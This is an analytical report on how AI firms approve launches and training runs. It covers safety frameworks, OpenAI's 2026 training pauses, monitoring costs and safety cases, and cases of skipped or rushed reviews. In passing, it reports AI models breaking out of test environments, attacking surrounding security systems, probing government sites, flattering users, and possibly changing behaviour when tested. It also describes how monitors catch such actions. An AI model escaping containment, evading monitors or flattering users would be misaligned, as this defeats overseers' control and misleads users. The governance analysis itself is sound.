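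The report should separate new waivers from open ones. If a firm grants six new waivers a quarter, each lasting three months, and never renews any, about six are open at a time. If it renews half of those that expire, about twelve are open, and if it renews three-quarters, about 24. The number of new waivers is six a quarter in each case, so an executive who saw only that figure would miss the increase in open waivers.

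A small rise in waivers is often due to chance. A firm that averages six new waivers a quarter has about a 15% chance of granting nine or more in any one quarter, even if nothing has changed. The chance of twelve or more is only about 2%, so a jump to twelve is worth investigating. The firm may have launched more products, so the report should also give waivers as a share of launches. If many teams need a waiver from the same requirement, the requirement may be out of date or its threshold too strict, and the safety office should revise it openly. If the waivers come mostly from one division in the last week of each quarter, the more likely cause is pressure to meet a launch date.

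The number of recorded waivers can also rise because people are reporting exceptions more honestly. When a firm begins to punish unrecorded exceptions, employees will record waivers for some exceptions they used to handle informally. Executives shouldn't set a target for reducing the number, since the easiest way to meet it is to stop recording waivers. A firm that makes 1,200 launches a year and reports no waivers should check a few of its approvals against the original test results.

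## Approving frontier models and large training runs

The refund team's agent uses a model that a frontier laboratory, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, has already built. The laboratory also has to decide whether to release that model. Unlike the refund team, it must first decide whether to start an expensive training run and, once the run is under way, whether to continue it.

### Why permission to train is a funding decision

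Much of the recent argument about training concerns reinforcement learning (RL). In this stage a model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and the training process makes high-scoring behaviour more common. An RL run that used 50,000 chips for 60 days, at $2 per chip per hour, would cost $144 million, about fourteen times the refund team's budget. No other project could use those chips in the meantime, and the laboratory can't quickly buy more. Whoever assigns the chips therefore makes the real funding decision, regardless of the yearly budget.

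Training also suits funding in stages, because engineers save copies of a model as it trains and can stop, test the latest copy and continue from it later. A laboratory can pay for a small run, study how the model behaves, and only then assign the chips for a large one. A pause that left all 50,000 chips idle for two weeks would waste $33.6 million, but the laboratory can usually lend most of them to other projects.

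A launch gate comes too late for some risks. Employees use unreleased models in their own research, and a model may run code and use software tools during training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that developing and testing models inside the company becomes riskier as the models improve.

### Who decides

In a frontier safety framework, an AI company lists abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping a beginner make a biological weapon, and describes the safeguards it will require if tests find them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three companies' frameworks, found that all three set conditions for halting development as well as release. The companies also said they would explore oversight by boards or outsiders.

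The frameworks that five companies published in 2025 divide the work as follows.

| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | What the rules can hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names | Release at one level of danger, and development at a higher one |
| Anthropic | Teams that report on the model's abilities and safeguards | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Release and further training |
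| Google DeepMind | Teams that draw up a response plan | Company safety councils | Release, and large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research |
| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model | Executive officers or their delegates | Release, and development if no safeguard is good enough |
| Amazon | The team that runs the tests | Senior leadership | Release |

In each case the decision-makers work for the company, and most of them are also responsible for its commercial success, so it matters who can overrule them. Anthropic's 2025 policy required its two decision-makers to notify the board, and a separate trust that elects some of the board's members, before releasing a model that needed stronger safeguards. The board could then object, but the policy didn't require its consent.

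OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is more explicit. The Safety Advisory Group reads one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards, then recommends a decision. The company's leaders may accept or reject the recommendation. They can also decide without the group, which can't "filibuster". The leaders appoint its members for one-year terms, so a member who often opposes the chief executive depends on him for reappointment. A committee of the board can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. A board can use this power more easily on a release than on a training run, because it can withdraw a product after launch but can't undo what a model did during training.

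The board committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that has followed OpenAI's restructuring, describes safety and security as the narrow area where the nonprofit kept total control. It argues that the nonprofit must therefore answer for how the company tests and supervises unreleased models.

The advisory group also depends on the staff who prepare its evidence. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split the work of its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, among existing teams. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied disbanding the team. A spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement report to the head of safety. The two accounts may describe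 the same arrangement. Specialists inside other teams know the models well, but they need a way to report a bad result without asking permission from the people whose model they tested.

### What the rules cover

OpenAI's framework tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It covers only severe harm, in which thousands of people are killed or badly hurt, or the economy loses at least hundreds of billions of dollars. A model at the High level could make an existing danger significantly worse, so OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. Some rules apply before release. For example, OpenAI must guard against misbehaviour by a model with High cyber ability before employees use it on a large scale.

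A model at the Critical level could create an unprecedented danger. In cybersecurity, this level includes models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The rules at this level also cover training, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. This is the framework's closest equivalent to a funding gate, because a project that is not allowed to train has no use for its chips.

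OpenAI had not written the Critical standard when it published the framework in April 2025. It said it had no models at that level and expected to update the document before it had any. The delay was understandable, since nobody could test safeguards on a model that didn't exist, but it meant the company might have to set the standard while an expensive model waited for approval.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document from May 2026, explains how the company meets California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. It includes much smaller disasters than the older framework does, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident. It mainly covers released models, and covers internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight. According to OpenAI (2026), the older framework remains the foundation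 for managing the most serious risks. Someone who read only the newer document could miss the rule about halting development.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), the French nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The criteria covered identifying, analysing and treating risks, as well as governance, which includes oversight. The companies scored between 8% and 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Almost none had set a numerical limit on the risk it would accept or said which AI capabilities would make it pause development.

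These scores measure what companies wrote in their frameworks. A company may be more careful than its framework or may ignore it, so a score of 35% doesn't mean that the company manages a third of its risks. SaferAI's finding about pausing is more useful than the totals, because an executive without a written stopping point has to choose one when stopping is most expensive.

### Anthropic's change of 2026

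Anthropic used to have the firmest rule about training. Under its earlier policy, if a model became dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards than the company could provide, Anthropic would stop training models that were as capable or more so. In February 2026, it replaced this rule with a weaker promise in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The new version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and many of the strictest safeguards are now in the second group. Time magazine reported that Anthropic would still consider delaying development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

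In return, Anthropic promised to disclose more by publishing a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models, with outside review in some cases. The public should learn more from these reports than it did under the old policy. But publishing a report doesn't restrict access to chips, and a company can miss a roadmap goal without stopping any work.

Anthropic argued that if one careful company stops while the others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. This is a serious argument, and OpenAI's framework similarly allows the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing its safeguards won't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the competitor. Anthropic's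 condition is harder for outsiders to check, because a company can nearly always find a reason to doubt that it is in the lead, especially when rivals keep their best models secret.

*Who Can Say No?* (McKee, 2026) gives some reason to think one company's restraint can matter. It compares fifty older mechanisms for controlling risky decisions and finds that almost all began as one rule at one point, adopted by one party that didn't wait for the rest. The mechanisms people remember may be the ones that spread, so the comparison can't show how often a lone rule fails.

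### OpenAI's pause

In July 2026 OpenAI had a security incident that affected Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI immediately stopped the research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, and then examined each kind of work before letting it resume.

On 7 August, OpenAI told reporters that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

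On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research environments, attacked them to find weaknesses, and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned frontier RL run was still on hold because it first wanted more evidence from smaller runs about how the model behaved and whether the safeguards worked. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the July incident specifically.

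In remarks quoted by the blog thezvi, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that the company was slowing its training because unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they didn't reliably behave as intended.

OpenAI continued some of Astra's training and testing that already met the new security requirements, while a significant number of other jobs waited for engineers to move them to safer systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work (making AI systems behave as people intend) first. This order was a funding decision because it gave safety researchers working systems while other projects had none.

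It is debatable whether OpenAI followed its own rule. The framework's table says to halt further development until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard, and OpenAI kept developing Astra on a smaller scale. But it had found only that it couldn't rule out the Critical level, and it was setting strict requirements for the work that continued. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework at the time. So OpenAI decided what was safe enough with Astra already in development, which a standard written in 2025 might have prevented.

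OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, says that the company restarted the largest run on 28 August, ten days after the announcement, once the new safety and security requirements were in place. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold. By then OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. It also believed that the safeguards were good enough for release.

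Some of the evidence was encouraging. In one set of tests, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and checked whether they would attack the security systems around them instead of solving the problem. An earlier model, without the safeguards it has in normal use, tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. But OpenAI doesn't give the number of tests. Even if Astra had behaved well in 100 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be close to 3%. OpenAI also doesn't say what result would have kept the large run on hold.

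McKee offers a stricter way to judge such decisions. He thinks a company has control only if someone there can notice that something is badly wrong, object, halt the system and undo the decision, and would personally face consequences for doing nothing. A company's answer to who can say no should include a named person, a date, a number, and a stop that someone has used or tested. OpenAI's August decision does quite well on this list, because the company gave dates and some numbers and used the stop. But neither of its two posts names who ordered the hold or who lifted it.

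### The second pause

On 25 September, less than a month after the restart, OpenAI stopped again, pausing training of its latest models after further incidents. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place, and that it expected to pause again in future. Under the refund team's proposal, confidence would not count as a requirement.

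The stop mechanism seems to have worked better this time. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, reports that in an incident on 20 September the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI decided not to restart the training run and planned a new one with more alignment work. The article doesn't identify the stopped run as the large one put on hold in August, so it's unclear whether the August run was cancelled.

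Abandoning a run is a much stronger decision than pausing it, because the laboratory loses the compute it has already spent, even though the chips can go to other work. Stopping the hypothetical $144 million run for good halfway through would lose $72 million of training. An executive who accepts such a loss shows other teams that the threat of cancellation is real. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, described resuming frontier training with stronger defences.

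Anthropic responded differently in August, saying its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But Anthropic had incidents of its own that summer. The Beijing newspaper reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability teams, froze the settings of some RL environments, and paused non-essential training. If this is right, Anthropic also used staff and compute to control risk, although its new policy no longer contained a firm promise to stop.

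### What monitoring costs

OpenAI's new monitoring uses simple detectors to inspect the model's internal activity at every token, which is a word or part of a word. Anything worrying goes to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system raising a concern. If the model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A model could therefore carry on for about an hour, and software can do a lot in that time.

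OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, and says the share varies a good deal between kinds of work. An RL run involves both inference, which means running the model to produce output, and changing the model. If 60% of the $144 million run goes on inference, monitoring costs about $17 million, or 12% of the run. If the laboratory has no spare chips, a 60-day run takes about a week longer.

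This is a large amount to spend on safety, and managers under pressure will want to reduce it. But OpenAI requires the monitoring for all RL training and testing in which sufficiently capable models use tools. A research team can't get chips for one of these runs without using the monitor, unless someone breaks or changes the rule.

### The pledge of 2023

To protect compute for safety work, OpenAI promised in July 2023 that over four years it would devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning AI systems much smarter than people. It set up a team called Superalignment to do this, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist.

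Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Anonymous people familiar with the team then told Fortune that OpenAI had never given it the promised 20% and had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Some of these people may have left unhappily, but their account agrees with what Leike said in public.

The pledge would have been hard to enforce even with more goodwill. It didn't say how much compute the team would get each year, so OpenAI could always promise to catch up later. It also covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. A laboratory with 100,000 chips on that date would have to give the team 20,000, which would be only 2% of the total if the laboratory later had a million.

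The 20% for monitoring is an estimate of what one safeguard requires, and it grows with the work that needs the safeguard. The 2023 pledge, by contrast, was meant to support open-ended research. No particular run depends on that research, so a manager could refuse it chips without delaying a product. A laboratory that wants to protect such research should probably set a monthly minimum and require the chief executive to sign off on any shortfall, as with a waiver. People outside the safety team would still need to see the figures.

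### Safety documents before training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues for a more general rule, under which companies would have to write structured safety documents, ideally safety cases, before continuing any frontier RL run. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments encourage AI companies to produce and share them. OpenAI's proposal moves the argument from release to the earlier stage of training, where it can control the use of chips.

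*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest account of the review process. The documents under review should cover how the company trains the model to behave and how it contains and monitors it. Someone who did not write them then prepares a dissenting report, looking for holes in the argument and giving a separate view of the risk. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety, and the chief scientist, review the result, and each can veto the run.

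OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the chief executive accept a risk against the advice of the Safety Advisory Group, whereas under the guidelines the head of safety alone could stop a run. It isn't clear whether the chief executive could then overrule her. If he could, her veto would only be a strong recommendation. The firm could settle this by requiring him, if he wants to overrule her, to sign a waiver and send it to the board committee before the run starts.

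Under the guidelines, a run should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alarm within a set time. This is safer than the August arrangement, which relied on staff to stop the run, because the run no longer continues when a tired engineer misses a message. The company should have a plan ready to pause every affected run if someone discovers a problem that undermines the safety case, such as a new security flaw. Leaders responsible for a run should answer for its safety in their performance reviews. The board's safety committee should be able to read the documents, and auditors should get enough access to check them.

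At the end of September, OpenAI had put this review partly into practice. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to turn the guidelines into rules. The company was reportedly putting the recommendations into effect internally and expecting to change them over the following weeks. The August restart came before the guidelines, so it isn't an example of a run that passed this review.

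### Can anyone write a convincing case?

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that the whole approach is premature. He mainly discusses a system in which a company must convince outside auditors before it releases a model, and must halt development if it cannot convince them. His first objection is that there are also dangers before release. Someone could steal a company's methods or an unreleased model, and a company that waits until the danger is close may not be able to stop in time. OpenAI's guidelines partly address this objection because they apply during training and cover the security of the research systems.

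His other main objection, which is harder to answer, is that nobody yet knows how to show, even in theory, that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on judgement while under heavy pressure to keep going, and he expects them to end up approving dangerous work. Companies might also get different treatment for reasons unrelated to safety.

Parts of a case can be tested. Before a run, a laboratory can plant 300 forbidden actions in recorded sessions and require the monitor to catch all of them, which would put its miss rate for actions of that kind below about 1%. It can also hold unannounced drills to see how fast a run stops. Like the refund team's requirements, these have an owner, a threshold and a cost. It is much harder to test whether the model itself is well behaved, because further training changes it. Even a perfect result proves little if the model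 recognises that it is in a test and adjusts its behaviour, which researchers should track under OpenAI's guidelines.

Westover would rather limit compute directly, for example by law. He suggests, for instance, capping companies' spending on computing for AI research at 10% of its level at the end of 2026 while researchers work out how to assess risk. An inspector could check compliance without judging whether any particular model is safe. But the cap would also stop a lot of harmless research, and companies would argue about which uses of their chips count. Westover accepts the loss of harmless research because he thinks the evidence already shows that developing AI at full speed is unsafe.

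A laboratory could use a milder version on its own by giving each new run a tenth of the requested chips and releasing the rest only after the monitor, the drills and the dissenting report have all produced results. For the invented run, that would put $14.4 million at risk before the first decision instead of $144 million, and an executive should find it easier to refuse the rest after spending only a tenth of the money.

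## How approval gets skipped, rushed or reduced to paperwork

An executive can refuse a launch or a training run only if someone brings it to her with enough time to decide and an honest account of the risks. This did not happen in several documented cases. The evidence comes from court testimony, company admissions, leaked documents and anonymous employees, and some of it is much stronger than the rest. Nearly all of it concerns testing and launches. Funding gates may fail just as often, but those failures leave less public evidence.

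### Skipped: the test of GPT-4 in India

In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up the procedures for a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review OpenAI's most capable models before release. Microsoft (2023) told the British government that certain models needed this review before their "first release or downstream deployment", and that the two companies had used it for GPT-4.

By then, an early version of GPT-4 had reached the public without the safety board's review. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, said that Microsoft had quietly tested the model in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 before the board approved it. Roose (2024) reported his account in The New York Times, along with a denial from Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, who said the tests had used no OpenAI models. After the article appeared, Shaw reversed himself and said Bing "did run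 a small flight", meaning a trial on some of its users, that included results from an early GPT-4. He confirmed that the board hadn't reviewed the trial beforehand and said that it approved it later.

In May 2026, Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, also described the missing review in court during Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, she didn't think the model itself posed a huge risk, but she wanted the company to set "strong precedents" before the technology became more powerful.

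Other parts of the story are less certain. Kokotajlo said the safety board heard that Bing was behaving strangely and did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely. The New Yorker reported that OpenAI had advised against the test, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. It also reported that Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI director, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which chief executive Sam Altman hadn't mentioned it.

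The trial gave some useful warnings. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* found that the new Bing's problems were already visible in November 2022, about three months before Microsoft announced the product. After the announcement, Microsoft had to limit conversations to five turns because the chatbot went wrong in long ones.

Microsoft's staff may have seen the trial as an experiment that needed no launch approval. A firm can prevent this misunderstanding by defining a launch as the first time anyone outside the firm uses the product, however few people that is. A trial on 1% of a service with 100 million users reaches a million people. The safety office can give each approved version a number, and software can block outside users from any version that lacks a number. A company that supplies a model to another can ask for this number before providing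 access.

### Claims that a model had been approved

OpenAI's directors also had trouble finding out what the safety board had approved. In winter 2022, Altman told them it had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, another director, later learned that it had approved only one. This comes from insiders who spoke to the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey for a book, which *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises. Their account doesn't show whether Altman misled the directors or was mistaken.

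Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in a deposition that Altman had told her the legal department had exempted a new model from the safety board's review. When a lawyer asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Murati had checked with a colleague named Jason, apparently the company's top lawyer, and his account didn't match Altman's, according to a Reuters report quoted by Lenz. An earlier Wall Street Journal article, described in Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*, identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo and also said that OpenAI's lead counsel had contradicted the claim.

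Sworn testimony is better evidence than an anonymous remark, but this is still one person's account of a conversation. It also doesn't prove that GPT-4 Turbo launched without a review. Piedmont Exedra reports that Musk's lawyer alleged this while questioning an expert on nonprofit governance, who answered on the assumption that it was true. Musk also has an AI company that competes with OpenAI. OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to agree that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that company's. Even if she is right, that doesn't show that every required review took place.

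Murati checked with the person who had supposedly granted the exemption, as a firm should expect everyone to do. A simple rule would be that an approval or exemption doesn't count until the approver records it, and that nobody else can report it on the approver's behalf. Directors should be able to read these records themselves. McCauley testified that she and her colleagues had little confidence that the information they received let them make informed decisions. With access to the safety board's records, Toner could have counted the approvals in a few minutes.

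### Rushed: testing to meet a launch date

Months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees told top executives by email that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives wrote back that testing had to go as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The New York Times saw the messages, and Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reprinted part of the Times report. The claim that OpenAI then added no security measures comes only from the employees.

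OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety concern seriously, has channels for reporting them, and knows it needs to improve faster, according to 杨's *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026). He didn't dispute the emails in the remarks quoted there. OpenAI had already admitted in a technical report that August that it had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments before they reached Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Nobody has shown that the monitoring the two employees wanted would have prevented the attack, though OpenAI included stricter monitoring in its response when it paused some training in August.

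Some employees had raised concerns about OpenAI's security practices even before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022, five people told Reuters (AsiaOne, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, 2026). In spring 2024, members of the safety team felt pressure to hurry a new test for catastrophic risks so that GPT-4o (also called GPT-4 Omni) could launch in May. OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before the tests began, according to a Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal. *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* (The Decoder) reports that the tests took one week and quotes an anonymous source as saying, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

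At most firms, the project calendar offers a less obvious warning sign than a party invitation. If the start of testing slips but the launch date stays the same, the tests will have to be shorter. Suppose the refund team's testers can hold 150 impostor conversations a day, so that the full 3,000 take 20 working days. With only five days left, they can hold 750. Even if no impostor succeeded, the testers could conclude only that the failure rate is below about 0.4%, four times the intended limit. Impostors could then succeed against as many as 200 customers a year instead of 50.

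Hiring four times as many testers could let the team finish in a week, but if the testers found a fault on the last day, the engineers would have no time to fix it and repeat the test. The proposal should therefore set a minimum period between the start of testing and the launch, including time for one round of repairs. If testing starts ten days late, the launch should move by ten days unless an executive signs a waiver.

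Warnings from staff need a different remedy. Top executives at OpenAI read and answered the two employees' emails, but those executives also cared about the launch date. A firm should treat such warnings like appeals by sending them to someone who isn't responsible for that date and requiring a signed answer within, say, five working days.

Staff also have to feel able to speak up. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he believed this could cost him shares worth about $1.7 million. OpenAI said it had never taken back such shares and would drop the clause. In October 2026, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's pause in place until independent oversight exists, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026).

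### Overruled: the risk evaluation for Bard

In March 2023 two reviewers in Google's Responsible Innovation group recommended against releasing Bard, a chatbot built to compete with ChatGPT, because they thought its statements could be false or dangerous. Two people told The New York Times that the group's director, Jen Gennai, then removed the recommendation from their risk evaluation and played down the risks. Gennai said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and sent the result to a committee of senior leaders, which approved a limited, experimental launch. Business Insider's *Two Google employees tried to stop the company from launching Bard* (2023) gives both accounts.

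Both sides therefore agree that Gennai changed the evaluation before it reached the decision-makers. They disagree about whether her changes made Bard look safer. Her statement is compatible with what the two people said, since she could have both added risks and removed a recommendation. She told the Times that reviewers weren't supposed to say whether a launch should go ahead, which would have been a reason to remove it. Leaving that decision to executives is defensible, but they should still know that the people who studied the product most closely would have stopped the launch.

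Google's employees had raised many other concerns. One tester asked Bard how to land a plane and regularly got advice that would lead to a crash, according to Bloomberg's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). Nearly 7,000 people viewed an internal message in which an employee called Bard "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it. Google described the release as cautious and limited, and some employees told Bloomberg that the checks were sufficient and that Bard was safer than its competitors.

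Google may also have relaxed its requirements before the review. Its leaders had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT in December 2022, and Gennai met her group that month to discuss faster releases. Products received readiness scores in several categories. Gennai said child safety would still need 100%, but for fairness, "we might be at 80, 85 percent, or something". A firm can reasonably accept a lower score in one category than in another, especially if it decides before anyone knows the results, but a reviewer couldn't use a figure this vague to refuse a product that scored 78%.

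Two employees also told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of most products were almost entirely voluntary. Google later reported that its reviews covered every generative AI project in 2023, so either the rules became stricter during the year or the two accounts describe different things.

A firm can protect reviewers' findings by locking the evaluation once they submit it and letting managers attach signed comments. An auditor can also compare the reviewers' last version with the one that reached the executives and ask who made each change.

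### Overruled: the flattering GPT-4o

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 that made ChatGPT much more sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with them too readily, praised bad ideas, and encouraged people's anger and doubts. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later, and OpenAI itself explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so there was no score to weigh against the good results. OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The trial was a poor guide because people tend to enjoy flattery, so a flattering model can do well in it.

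OpenAI then changed its launch rules. It promised to treat behaviour problems, including personality and deception, as reasons to block a launch, even when it couldn't measure them precisely and the user trials looked good. This is sensible, but it is in some tension with the principle that two honest testers should be able to agree on whether a product meets a requirement. If one tester's vague discomfort can stop a release, product teams will soon complain that the rule is arbitrary, and executives may start to ignore it.

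A firm can keep the testers' judgement and still have a clear rule by counting objections. Suppose five experienced testers try each update without discussing it. Each objects to half of the bad updates and, by mistake, to a tenth of the good ones. If one objection is enough to stop a launch, the testers will stop 97% of the bad updates but also 41% of the good ones. If two are needed, they will stop 81% of the bad updates and only 8% of the good ones. These figures are invented and assume that the testers' mistakes are independent. When a launch is stopped, the firm can use the delay to write a proper test for whatever bothered the testers.

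### The wrong requirement, properly approved

Meta's approval process apparently worked as intended, but the people in it approved a terrible rule. An internal document of more than 200 pages, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, set out for staff and contractors what the company's chatbots could acceptably say. In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported that the standards allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children, give some false medical information, and make some statements that demean people because of their race. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards.

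Meta confirmed the document was genuine. It removed the passages on romantic conversations with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages were erroneous and inconsistent with company policies, which prohibit content that sexualises children. He also admitted the company had enforced its rules inconsistently. The Reuters report doesn't show how often Meta's chatbots behaved this way with children, or whether each approver had read those pages.

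People who approve a 200-page document may not have read all of it. At three minutes a page, reading it takes ten hours, and a busy lawyer could easily read only the sections on legal risk and assume that a child-safety specialist had read the rest. Several signatures can make a document look well checked when each approver has read only part of it. The sign-off should state which pages each approver read and what question they answered.

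Someone has to check the written standard itself to catch a mistake like this. Better testing wouldn't have caught it, because a chatbot that flirted with a child could have met the standard. Meta's document contained sample prompts with acceptable and unacceptable answers, which are much easier to judge than general principles. A firm could show the fifty most sensitive examples to a few parents, teachers and doctors who don't work for it. If it would be embarrassed to show them an example, it should reconsider the rule before the launch.

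### Reduced to paperwork

A team can also complete every form on time and learn nothing from it. This failure is harder to document because the file looks complete. The best evidence comes from researchers' interviews with people inside technology companies.

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed technology workers responsible for bringing AI ethics into product development. They found that companies' policies, daily practices and results were only loosely connected, and described three obstacles. Product launches took priority over ethics. Managers rewarded results they could measure, and ethics was hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that ethics staff depended on. Much of the work depended on individuals persuading colleagues to care, which put their careers at some risk, especially if they came from marginalised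 groups.

The law professor Ari Ezra Waldman found similar problems in privacy work, where companies have had formal rules for longer. His book *Industry Unbound* (2021) draws on internal documents and interviews with scores of technology employees. He argues that companies often practise "symbolic compliance", producing policies, training courses, assessments and audits that resemble protection without changing products much. Regulators may then accept the documents as proof that the company obeys the law. American federal auditors found a similar gap between agencies' security plans and their actual preparations.

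Both studies may over-represent people who were frustrated with their employer and so keener to talk to a researcher. Neither measured how many users the missing safeguards harmed. The findings also depend on who was interviewed. *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), by Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, drew mainly on interviews with corporate privacy leaders and gave a more favourable view of how seriously companies took privacy. Waldman also interviewed the engineers who built the products, and found that the leaders' commitment often didn't reach them. Both findings can be true at the same firm, which is a reason to ask engineers as well as the head of safety whether a review process works.

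The usual reply to Waldman's criticism is that even a dull form creates a record and names someone who is responsible. The cases in this section give that reply some support. Two employees' emails let a newspaper show what OpenAI's executives had known. Meta couldn't plausibly deny rules it had written down. Microsoft's spokesman first gave a false answer about the India trial, which a proper approval record might have prevented.

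An approval record mostly helps people who investigate afterwards. It protects users beforehand only if someone who can act on it reads it. In an article on OpenAI's decision to split up its Preparedness team, TNW points out that a central risk team can become a place where warnings "go to be filed rather than acted on". Adding questions to the approval form won't help and will probably make this worse, because each extra question leaves the reader less time for the others.

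A better remedy is to ask each team after its review what it changed because of the assessment. The refund team could say that it added a queue for large refunds. Some teams will have changed nothing because their products were already safe. But if 110 of the invented firm's 120 full reviews changed nothing, the firm is probably sending the wrong products to review or asking the wrong questions.

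### Warning signs

Most of these failures leave traces that a safety office could check for monthly. Each trace can have an innocent explanation, so the office should ask about it before accusing anyone.

| Warning sign | Where to look | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A product has outside users but no approval | The list of running products, compared with the list of approvals | The team registered it under an earlier name |
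| The only evidence of an exemption is a colleague's word | The approver's own records | The approver forgot to record it |
| Testing starts late, but the launch date doesn't move | The project calendar | The team hired more testers |
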